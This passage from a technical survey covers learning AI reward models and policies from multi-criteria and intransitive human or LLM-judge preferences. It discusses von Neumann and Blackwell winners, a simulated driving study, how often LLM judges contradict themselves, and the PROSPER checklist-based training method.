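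With more objectives, only the guarantee near equal weights remains. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers can't identify an arbitrary number of objectives, whatever the model. A developer can always recover the policy for exactly equal weights, even from the clear preferences alone. The answer "incomparable" helps find the other trade-offs.

### Tests with simulated raters

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent on a grid of 25 cells. The first objective rewards the agent for being in the bottom-right corner, and the second for being near the top row. One version adds a third objective, which rewards it for keeping away from two obstacles. A program that follows their model exactly, with a known sensitivity of 0.5, compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step routes.

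With two objectives, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons. With three, part of the penalty for approaching obstacles appeared in the other two objectives, as one would expect from a rotation. The experiment didn't include training policies on the learned rewards.

Bianconi's thesis tests an earlier version of the model more fully on a similar grid. It also tests an alternative with a separate score for each way the objectives can conflict. The two models gave similar predictions, but the alternative needs 2^d − 2 scores for incomparability, or 1,022 with ten objectives. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same data without the incomparable pairs learned roughly the average of the objectives.

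The non-convex loss caused little trouble in these tests. Bianconi fitted each model ten times from different starting points. With three objectives, the earlier version's final losses ranged only from 5,202 to 5,205. He suggests that the loss behaves almost like a convex one when few pairs are incomparable.

The amount of data mattered more. The table shows the alternative model's F1 score for predicting the answers to comparisons, which is 1 if all predictions are correct.

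| Comparisons used for training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.68 |
| 44,850 | 0.90 |

At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about 14 hours for 5,000 comparisons and 125 hours for the full set. Real tasks also tend to have far more than 25 features.

Bianconi then replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. The F1 score was 0.74 with 0.1% wrong answers, 0.78 with 1%, 0.71 with 10% and 0.64 with 20%. The rise from 0.74 to 0.78 suggests that small differences mean little, but the model clearly did worse when 10% or more of the answers were wrong.

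All these raters were programs that already had numerical objectives. Bianconi knew of no public dataset in which people could label pairs as incomparable. It is therefore unclear whether people would use the label only for conflicts between objectives, as the model assumes, or also for pairs they find confusing or tedious to compare.

### How many objectives are there?

The model also requires the number of objectives in advance. It might be possible to infer this number from the pattern of incomparable pairs. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (2025), studied this problem without assuming any model of how the rater's answers arise. They start from a transitive ranking of behaviours that may leave some pairs incomparable, and look for objectives such that one behaviour ranks at least as high as another exactly when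 it scores at least as high on every objective.

The smallest possible number of objectives is the ranking's *order dimension*, the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the comparisons in the original one. For A, B and C, which are all incomparable, the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A are enough because they disagree about every pair. A ranking and its reverse are enough for any number of mutually incomparable replies, so many incomparable pairs don't imply many objectives.

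Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove that constructing the smallest set of objectives is NP-hard. Even deciding whether three are enough is hard. A sufficient number is easier to find, because a ranking never needs more objectives than the number of behaviours in its largest mutually incomparable group. But this upper limit can be much higher than necessary. For example, the limit for ten mutually incomparable replies is ten, although two objectives are enough.

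Comparing policies by the ranking alone, without numerical objectives, is difficult because policies can be random. Bianconi repeats an example from their work with three behaviours, ranked first, second and third. One policy produces the first and second behaviours half the time each. The other produces the first 80% of the time and the third 20%.

| Utilities of the three behaviours | First policy | Second policy |
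|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Both sets of utilities fit the ranking, but they favour different policies. Drago, Mussi and Metelli therefore say that one policy dominates another only if it has a higher average utility under every set that fits the ranking. Neither policy in the example dominates the other.

For a complete ranking, we can easily check this by going down the ranking and comparing, for each behaviour, the policies' chances of producing one at least as good. In the example, the second policy is more likely to produce the top-ranked behaviour (80% against 50%), but the first policy is more likely to produce one of the top two (100% against 80%).

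If some behaviours are incomparable, the check must cover every complete ranking that extends the original one. Ten mutually incomparable behaviours have more than 3.6 million (10!) such rankings. Drago, Mussi and Metelli conjecture that no efficient method exists for this check. Bianconi gives this as a reason to learn numerical rewards, even though they add assumptions about how much better one behaviour is than another.

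### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

The philosophy paper *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that agents built as multi-objective optimisers can't recognise incommensurable options. These are options that someone can't rank as better, worse or equally good because they serve different objectives.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum has this problem. With equal weights, it treats A and C as tied, so the slight improvement from A to A+ makes it prefer A+ to C.

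Computing the Pareto front doesn't solve the problem, because some choices between options on the front are easy. Suppose a reply E scores 4.9 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, while the refusal A scores 5 and 1. Neither dominates the other, but few people would hesitate to give up 0.1 points of safety for four points of helpfulness.

A model trained on four kinds of answer can separate these cases. With γ = 0.5 and the other constants as before, it predicts that a rater will call E better than A 54% of the time and call the two incomparable 33% of the time. For A and C, "incomparable" is the most likely answer, at 53%. This at least partly answers the philosophical argument, though the model only predicts which choices a rater would find hard.

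The prediction is also lost if the developer uses the model only to obtain rewards, because an agent trained on a weighted sum of those rewards will again rank A and C or treat them as tied. To preserve the prediction, the developer would have to run the model alongside the agent and have the agent ask the user or stay with its current plan whenever "incomparable" is the most likely answer.

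## Driving policies compared on several criteria: von Neumann and Blackwell winners

An agent that faces a hard choice can also choose at random, using game theory to set the probabilities. Voting theorists developed this method for a single overall comparison. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) extends it to several criteria and tests it on simulated cars.

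### A random answer to a cycle

Under the threshold rule, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so each of the three painkiller replies loses to another. Suppose a chatbot gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who knows these probabilities, but not the result of the draw, picks a reply to compare with the chatbot's. If a tie counts as half a win, the chatbot's chances of winning are:

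- a/2 + b against A
- b/2 + c against B
- c/2 + a against C

These always add up to 3/2, so the chatbot can't do better than 1/2 against all three. It gets exactly 1/2 against each only if a = b = c = 1/3. With any other probabilities, at least one reply beats it more than half the time.

This mixture is the *von Neumann winner*. Let P(π, π′) be the probability that a reply drawn from the mixture π beats one drawn from π′. Two players each choose a mixture, the first to make P high and the second to make it low. The von Neumann winner is the π that maximizes P against its strongest opponent. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference who commits first. A player who commits second can always get 1/2 by copying the other, so some mixture must guarantee 1/2 to a player who commits first. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a *Nash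 equilibrium*. If one option beats every other, the von Neumann winner is that option alone.

Voting theorists call the same mixture a *maximal lottery*. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) traces it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

When the winning margins in a three-way cycle differ, each option's probability in the von Neumann winner is proportional to the margin in the pair that doesn't include it. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 60% and A beats C 80%. The margins above 50% are 10, 10 and 30 points, so B, the option outside the 30-point pair, gets 60%, and A and C get 20% each.

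A small change in opinion can change the mixture sharply. As A's lead over C shrinks towards zero, the mixture approaches half A and half C. Once C is even slightly ahead of A, it beats both other replies and its probability jumps to 1. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) therefore proposes choosing the mixture with the best worst case over a range of plausible populations.

The von Neumann winner avoids some problems of the Borda count. Among the five raters whose fitted reward put B first, a majority prefers A to each of the other replies, so A gets probability 1 however many copies of C the developer adds. But adding an option can still raise the probability of an existing one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) starts with two options, the less popular of which gets probability 0. It then adds a third option that loses to the less popular one but beats the more popular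 one, which creates a cycle. If all three majorities are the same size, the less popular option's probability rises to 1/3.

### Training against an opponent

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which can represent cycles because it reads two replies together and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. With enough data, these estimates, unlike fitted rewards, don't depend on how often raters saw each pair. Training then repeats three steps:

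1. The chatbot writes one reply to a prompt, and an opponent writes another.
2. The preference model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the chatbot's reply.
3. The training program uses this estimate as the reward for updating the chatbot, with the usual penalty for moving far from its starting point.

If the opponent is always the latest version of the chatbot, training may cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Averaging all the past versions can solve this, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues instead train the chatbot against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that, for a finite list of replies, the chatbot's own policy then approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. After T updates, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/T.

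They also give an example in which the equilibrium is steadier than a fitted reward. Three groups of raters each have a preference within a different pair of three replies and are indifferent about the other two pairs. Together, their preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, the equilibrium assigns the replies probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. Reward training with no penalty would pick a single reply, and a tiny change in the group sizes could change which one.

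In a text summarisation test judged by Google's PaLM 2 model, the best version of the method beat ordinary reward training in 60% of comparisons. Training only against the latest version won 49%, and training only against the starting version won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that the test doesn't show their method is superior, because the two approaches used different learned models and nobody had tuned the settings carefully.

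*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of training approximates a maximal lottery. According to Halpern and colleagues, several later training methods follow the same template.

### Cycles in long tasks

These methods compare finished replies. A robot may act for thousands of steps, and comparing whole runs of that length shows little about which actions were good. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares single moments, each consisting of a state and an action. In its *Markov decision contest*, a preference function compares any two such moments, and its preferences may be cyclic. One policy beats another if a random moment from its long-run behaviour is, on average, preferred to a random moment from the other's.

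They prove two results for tasks in which every fixed policy eventually settles into one recurring pattern. First, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so cyclic preferences, unlike different discount factors, don't force the agent to remember its past. Second, a linear program of moderate size can find an optimal policy. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the program needs only 41 variables.

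For larger tasks, an approximate method repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that do well against the current policy. In one test, a simulated walker can be tall, fast or stable. Tall beats fast, fast beats stable and stable beats tall, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. The walker came closer to this even split as training went on. The method learned faster than an earlier one on this task and on another with cyclic preferences. On 11 standard tasks without cycles, one version was significantly better on 6 or 7 and worse on 1.

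The contest only averages comparisons between moments, so it can't represent a preference for a steady walk over one that keeps changing style unless the state includes a record of recent movements.

### A separate table for each criterion

The von Neumann winner relies on the assumption that a mixture's chance of winning is the average of its components' chances. Bhatia and colleagues give an illustrative example where this fails. One car drives comfortably and another drives fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. Under the assumption, a car that switches between the two styles at random can't beat both. But a majority prefers it to each of them because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

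They suggest that the assumption may still hold for each criterion separately. Their method has three steps:

1. For each criterion, raters compare every pair of options on that criterion alone. The results form one table of win rates per criterion.
2. The designer chooses a *target set* of acceptable results, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and 40% on speed. If a result is acceptable, any result that is at least as good on every criterion must be acceptable too.
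3. A program looks for a mixture that stays in the target set whatever the opponent does. If there is none, it picks the mixture that comes closest.

Let P(π, π′) now be the list of win rates of π against π′, one for each criterion, and let S be the target set. The *Blackwell winner* is the mixture π that minimises

max over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S).

The Blackwell winner is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. If we measure distance by the largest shortfall on any criterion, the Blackwell winner is the mixture whose largest shortfall is smallest.

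With one criterion and a target win rate of at least 1/2, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner. Weighted sums are also a special case. For any weights, if the target is a weighted average win rate of at least 1/2, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner of the weighted average of the tables.

The calculation is manageable because, for a convex target set, the quantity to minimise is convex in π, so a search can't get stuck at a mixture that is only locally best. The program also needs to check only opponents that always choose the same option, since an opponent can't do better by mixing options than by choosing its best single one.

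With d options and k criteria, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best possible distance is roughly

d²k / ε²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of options quadruples this figure, and doubling the number of criteria doubles it. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, for a target of 1/2 on every criterion, no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 12,500 comparisons. Open-ended chatbot replies are far too numerous for such tables.

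### Why it matters who moves first

Suppose raters compare replies A, B and C on safety and helpfulness, always identify the higher-scoring one, and count a reply as tied with itself. The target is a win rate of at least 1/2 on each criterion. The table gives the chatbot's win rates as (safety, helpfulness).

| Chatbot's policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
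| Always B | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| Always C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| A or C by coin toss | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/4) |

Any single reply can lose every comparison on one of the criteria. The coin toss guarantees a win rate of at least 1/4 on both criteria, and no mixture can guarantee more. If a mixture gives A with probability a and C with probability c, its safety win rate against A is a/2 and its helpfulness win rate against C is c/2. These can't both exceed 1/4, since a + c is at most 1. The coin toss is therefore the Blackwell winner, although it misses the target by 1/4.

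If the chatbot's developer could choose after the opponent, copying the opponent's mixture would give exactly 1/2 on both criteria. Moving first guarantees 1/4 and moving second guarantees 1/2, so the minimax theorem does not hold here. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to Blackwell* that the usual self-play methods therefore cannot be extended directly, because their proofs rely on the theorem.

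The reason is that the opponent can concentrate on one criterion. Against the coin toss, always giving A lowers the chatbot's result on safety, and always giving C lowers its result on helpfulness. If the opponent mixed A and C equally, these effects would cancel out and the chatbot would get 1/2 on each criterion. With a single criterion, the chatbot's result against an equal mix of two opponents is the average of its results against each, but with several criteria, its worst result can be better against the mix than against either opponent alone.

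Blackwell's own solution was to repeat the game. A player who sees the opponent's earlier moves can adjust, and in this example can bring the average win rates on both criteria as close to 1/2 as desired. A developer who has to commit to one policy can't do this, so Bhatia and colleagues look for the smallest shortfall instead.

When the criteria in this example are combined in a weighted sum, no choice of weights makes the coin toss the only von Neumann winner. A wins if safety has more than half the weight, and C wins if it has less. With equal weights, every pair ties, so every mixture wins, including always giving B.

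However, a Blackwell winner can include a Pareto-dominated option. If the options also include the improved refusal A+, which dominates A, a coin toss between A and C still guarantees 1/4 on both criteria, and so does one between A+ and C. Both are Blackwell winners because the extra helpfulness of A+ doesn't improve the worst case. A designer would have to add a rule that replaces dominated options.

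### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues programmed five driving policies and tested them on three simulated roads: one empty, one with cones and one with other cars. About 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched animations of each pair of policies. They said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they preferred overall.

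The researchers had fixed two target sets in advance. The first required a win rate of at least 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on the other criteria. The second required at least 25% on each criterion, and win rates on aggressiveness and collision risk that add up to at least 90%. The resulting Blackwell winners, R1 and R2, are mixtures of the five policies:

| Policy | Behaviour | Share in R1 | Share in R2 |
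|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | keeps right, moves slowly | 9% | 1% |
| Fast | keeps left, drives as fast as it can | 15% | 1% |
| Cautious | avoids collisions | 30% | 31% |
| Attracted | steers towards cars and obstacles | 15% | 2% |
| Opportunist | keeps to the centre, gets ahead of others | 31% | 65% |

A majority of participants preferred Cautious overall to each of the other four policies, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights participants reported.

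Cautious fails the second target because it beats Fast on quickness in only 11% of comparisons. Opportunist does so in 32%, but its win rates against Cautious on aggressiveness and collision risk add up to only 86%. R2 combines the two policies and meets every requirement.

In the second phase, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. The mixtures drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so they switched policies several times during a drive on the longer roads. The table shows how many people chose each mixture over Cautious.

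| Question | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 22% | 66% |
| More predictable | 32% | 61% |
| Quicker | 76% | 44% |
| More conservative | 20% | 71% |
| Less collision risk | 32% | 59% |
| Preferred overall | 29% | 66% |

R2 beat the von Neumann winner by 66% to 34% (p = 0.03), but R1 lost to it by 71% to 29%. The hypothesis was that at least one of the mixtures would win, which gave it two chances to succeed. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.06, so the evidence for R2 is only suggestive.

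R1's defeat may have little to do with its target set. According to the first-phase tables, Opportunist on its own also meets the first target, and so do many mixtures. All of them are Blackwell winners, and the software happened to return R1, which includes a 15% share of a policy that steers towards obstacles. People preferred Opportunist to R1 by 61% to 39%. When a designer sets a loose target, the result therefore depends largely on which winner the software returns.

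The results also cast doubt on the method's assumption that a mixture's win rate on each criterion is an average of its components' win rates. Under that assumption, the first-phase tables would give both mixtures between 43% and 47% against Cautious on all five criteria, but the actual figures range from 20% to 76%. The second phase used different people, but that can't explain why the same 41 people judged R1 and R2 so differently. Viewers probably judged each drive as a whole, including the switches between styles.

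The study also didn't test a cycle in overall preference, since Cautious beat every other policy. Two of the criteria did produce cycles. On conservativeness, for example, Slow beat Attracted, Attracted beat Cautious and Cautious beat Slow. But the majorities were between 52% and 57%, which could easily be chance with so few people.

### The compromise that gets no weight

In the painkiller example, a coin toss between A and C has the same average scores as always giving B, yet the Blackwell winner never gives B. The win rates show that B is less safe than A, but not that the gap is only 1 point, compared with 2 points for C. Someone who dislikes extremes would reasonably object to ruling out B.

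The severity of the problem depends on how reliably raters notice small differences. Suppose a reply that leads by 1 point on a criterion wins with probability 1/2 + m₁, and one that leads by 2 points wins with probability 1/2 + m₂. Always giving B then guarantees a win probability of at least 1/2 − m₁ on both criteria, while the coin toss guarantees at least 1/2 − m₂/2, so B is better if m₂ is more than twice m₁.

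| How raters judge | 1-point lead wins | 2-point lead wins | B guarantees | Coin toss guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always notice | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 73% | 88% | 27% | 31% |
| Often miss small gaps | 55% | 90% | 45% | 30% |

Raters who, like Tversky's students, overlook small differences therefore bring the compromise back, but only because they disagree or make mistakes. If a difference is tiny but obvious, the better reply still wins every time.

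The von Neumann winner has the same limitation. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes maximal lotteries as ordinal, meaning that they use the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. In the college chatbot example, 80% of users would still outvote the 20% who have far more to gain. The loss is limited if people and options can be treated as points in a space, with distance representing dissatisfaction. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* reports a 2024 proof by Charikar and colleagues that a maximal lottery then has a *distortion* of 3, meaning that its average distance from the voters is at most three times that of the best option.

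### When a random policy is a bad idea

A mixture can also be unattractive because it is random. If a chatbot tosses a coin to choose between refusing the painkiller question and answering it in full, two people with the same question can get different treatment for no good reason. A user can also keep asking. After three independent attempts, the chance of having received the full answer at least once is 7/8, which removes most of the safety the refusals were meant to provide.

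Random choice is easier to defend when many small decisions add up, as they do for the walker. It also may not look erratic. In the driving study, 61% of people found R2 more predictable than Cautious, although they had been told in the instructions to expect some random behaviour.

A developer could also use the mixture only as a warning of disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that a maximal lottery spreads its probability over the options in a cycle and so reflects the disagreement. When several very different replies get substantial probability, the chatbot could ask the user what matters most instead of picking one at random.

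If the developer wants a single reply, the Blackwell criterion cannot separate A, B and C in the painkiller example, because all three guarantee 0. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that if the opponent chooses both the criterion and the competing policy, every policy may look bad even if some are better than others. Their version for language models therefore penalises the opponent for moving far from a reference policy.

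## Language-model judges with checklists

Bhatia and colleagues asked about 50 people to compare five driving policies. Training a chatbot takes far more comparisons, so developers often use a second language model, the *judge*, to make them. Some now also give the judge a checklist, so that it checks several criteria instead of giving one overall judgment. The judge can still rank answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. Zhang and colleagues developed a training method called PROSPER to handle such cycles.

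### Training against a checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues published a dataset of such checklists in 2025. It starts from real conversations between users and chatbots. For each user prompt, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family wrote a checklist for that prompt alone. For the painkiller question, the items might be:

- Does the reply say whether the two drugs are safe to combine?
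- Does it give the maximum doses?
- Does it say when to ask a pharmacist?

Their training method, *reinforcement learning from checklist feedback* (RLCF), has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt.
2. The judge scores each reply on each item, without seeing the other replies.
3. Another model gives each item a weight, and the program adds up the weighted scores to get one reward per reply.
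4. Training makes the highest-scoring reply more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

In PROSPER, the judge compares two replies at a time. For each checklist item, it rates the first reply from 0 (much worse than the second) to 4 (much better). Judges tend to favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, so the program collects five ratings in each order. It then averages the ten ratings and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, like a win rate.

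### Two sources of cycles

A judge's preferences can form a cycle even on a single checklist item. If three replies are equally clear and the judge has to pick the clearer one in each pair, its picks are close to coin tosses, and three coin tosses produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Merging several items into one verdict can also produce a cycle, even if the judge ranks the replies consistently on every item. May's students and Tversky's threshold rule both cycled this way, and a group of raters who each have a consistent ranking can do the same.

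Intransitivity can arise when a program averages pairwise verdicts or when the judge gives one overall verdict per pair. RLCF's weighted sum can't cause it, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that it can. RLCF adds up scores that each reply received on its own, so each reply ends up with a single number, and ranking replies by a single number can't produce a cycle.

Combining criteria can produce cycles even when no judge is involved. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on exam questions and treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on each pair of models. A measure abstains if the two models are nearly level on it. The paper concludes that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency count together. However, it tried all 20 combinations of three out of six measures and counted an exam subject as cyclic if any combination produced a cycle,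 which makes cycles easier to find.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges. The judges compared three chatbots' replies to each of 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. Xu and colleagues repeated this with four sets of chatbots. The table shows the share of instructions on which the verdicts were not transitive.

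| Judge | Near-ties count as ties | Every pair has a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.25% to 2.0% |

The first column treats a pair as tied if the judge's preference for either reply is between 47.5% and 52.5%. Most of the cases it counts therefore resemble the intransitive ties under the Pareto extension rule and are not cycles. If every pair must have a winner, the weaker judge's preferences are intransitive about as rarely as the stronger judge's. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo has fixed biases, such as favouring longer replies, that make its rankings consistent for bad reasons.

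GPT-4 Turbo gave intransitive verdicts most often when comparing three closely matched chatbots, doing so on 68 instructions. Swapping the order of two replies reversed at least one verdict on 67 of them. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, but only one of these 68 cases supports them. Still, position bias need not be the main cause, because closely matched replies make both reversals and intransitive verdicts more likely.

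Giving GPT-4 Turbo a checklist reduced the number of intransitive cases only from 68 to 64 and left the number of strict cycles at 23. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering raised the number of intransitive cases from 68 to 153. The judge still gave one verdict per pair in these tests, so it had to combine the checklist items itself.

Asking a judge about one criterion at a time avoids merging the criteria, but its preferences can still be cyclic. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents in this way. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of the triples of summaries were cyclic, depending on the judge, and 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cyclic triple. On fluency, up to 67% of the documents had one.

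These larger figures are less serious than they seem, because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one. The judge with the 0.8% rate had cycles on 33%. Mistral Small, the judge with the 4.1% rate, had its cycles concentrated on a few documents that it could hardly judge at all. Random cycles at that rate would affect about 90% of documents, but it had cycles on only half. On one document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, and the maximum possible for eight summaries is 20.

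Zhang and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using a checklist. A 14-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-14B, compared replies to 100 prompts they had kept out of the training data. In one version it received the whole checklist and gave a single verdict, and in the other it judged each item separately. With enough replies per prompt, both versions often produced cycles. Judging the items separately made both cycles and cases in which no reply beat all the others less common, but didn't eliminate either.

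This comparison favours separate items, because Zhang and colleagues average the rate over the items. Suppose a checklist has five items, and the verdicts on each form a cycle 20% of the time, independently of the others. The average rate is 20%, but the chance of a cycle on at least one item is 67%. A training method that uses every item has to handle cycles at the higher rate.

A low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that always preferred the longer reply would have no cycles at all. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. The Llama model had the fewest cycles in all four datasets. The Qwen model's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the process, although it had the most cycles in three of the four.

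Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they added cases. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced cases, in which the share falls towards zero. But they drew their smaller groups at random from the same cases, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the whole set. The constant share is therefore compatible with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise.

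Other researchers try to make the judges more consistent. *ELSPR* (2025) removes intransitive comparisons from the data used to train a judge. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges and estimates how reliable each one is. All the judges measured above are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models.

### The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner

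PROSPER searches for a policy that does well even though cycles remain. It targets a version of the Blackwell winner in which the opponent is penalized for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the chatbot before training.

The value of a policy π is

V(π) = min over w and π′ of E[w(x) · P(π, π′ | x) + β KL(π′(x) ‖ π_ref(x))].

P(π, π′ | x) lists π's win rates against π′ on prompt x, one for each checklist item. The weights w(x) are at least 0 and add up to 1. E is the average over prompts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the opponent matches the reference policy and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The *Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner* is a policy with the highest possible V.

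Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three painkiller replies a third of the time, and the judge always identifies which reply is safer and which is more helpful. The table shows V for four policies.

| Policy | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Opponent fixed at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| A or C by coin toss | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

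The coin toss still does best at any finite β, but the compromise B now scores well above the two extremes. The coin toss's lead over B shrinks as β grows and disappears when the opponent can't move. A developer who needs a single reply can therefore use V to choose B, which the original Blackwell criterion couldn't separate from A and C.

### How PROSPER finds it

The definition involves choosing the chatbot's policy, the opponent's policy and the weights. PROSPER solves for the last two with formulas, so only the chatbot needs training.

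**The opponent.** For a fixed chatbot policy and fixed weights, the opponent's best policy gives reply y′ a probability proportional to

π_ref(y′) × e^(−P(π, y′)/β),

where P(π, y′) is the chatbot's weighted win rate against y′. The opponent thus takes the replies that the reference policy would give and shifts probability towards those that beat the chatbot. If the chatbot always gives B, the criterion is safety and β = 1, the opponent gives A 51% of the time instead of a third and C only 19%. The program can estimate this from a few sampled replies, so it needs no second chatbot to play the opponent.

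**The worst item.** With this opponent, the chatbot's value on item k is

−β log(average of e^(−P_k(π, y′)/β) over replies y′ from π_ref).

For general weights, the weighted average of the items replaces P_k, and the result is a concave function of the weights. A concave function is lowest at a corner of the region, where one item has all the weight. The program therefore calculates the value for each item on the prompt's checklist and keeps the lowest.

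**The update.** Let g(z) be the chance that reply z beats the opponent's replies on the worst item. Ideally, the program would multiply the probability of every possible reply by e^(ηg(z)), where η is the step size, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. There are too many replies for that. Instead, it samples a reply z from the current chatbot and a reply z′ from the reference policy, and adjusts the chatbot so that

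(1/η) × [ln(π_new(z)/π_old(z)) − ln(π_new(z′)/π_old(z′))] ≈ g(z) − g(z′).

This is an ordinary least-squares regression over many such pairs. The unknown rescaling factor is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels.

Suppose the chatbot almost always refuses the painkiller question. Its worst item is helpfulness, and with β = 1 the values of g are about 0.12 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.81 for C. One step with η = 1 doubles the odds of C relative to A. If the chatbot later gives C too often, safety becomes the worst item and the next step lowers those odds.

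Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies along the way has a value within

O(√(1/T) + √(Cε))

of the best possible. Here ε is a limit on the average squared error of the regression in every round. C is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a reply and the probability that the reference policy gives it. The second term is therefore small only if the regression fits well and the reference policy already gives the best policy's replies reasonably often. The proof doesn't need transitive verdicts on any item, nor does it need the minimax theorem, which fails with several criteria.

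The guarantee is too weak to explain the experiments. It doesn't identify which of the T policies is good. The proof also uses exact values of g, while the program estimates them from two sampled replies on each side. In addition, the first term has an unwritten factor that grows with the number of possible replies. Zhang and colleagues trained for only two rounds, with replies of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which puts the bound far above 1, the largest possible value of V.

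### Results on a small chatbot

The experiments compare PROSPER with RLCF and two simplified versions of PROSPER, using each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. In the *single-verdict* version, the judge receives the whole checklist and gives one verdict per pair. In the *fixed-opponent* version, the opponent always uses the reference policy. Both benchmarks in the table measure how often another model, GPT-5 mini, prefers the chatbot's replies to those of a fixed baseline. The adjusted scores correct for judges' bias toward longer replies or a particular style.

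| Chatbot | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Single verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER raised the Arena-Hard score by 6.8 points, but by only 1.9 after adjusting for style. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 18.3 points, though the single-verdict version scored slightly higher than PROSPER on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. On 500 new prompts, the judge used in training preferred PROSPER's replies to the original chatbot's about three quarters of the time, and to RLCF's about two thirds of the time.

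The RLCF row comes from a new implementation by Zhang and colleagues. The chatbot that Viswanathan and colleagues released scores about the same on three of the measures, but it scores 28.1 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 17.2 for the new implementation. PROSPER's lead over the released chatbot on that measure is therefore closer to 10 points than to 20.

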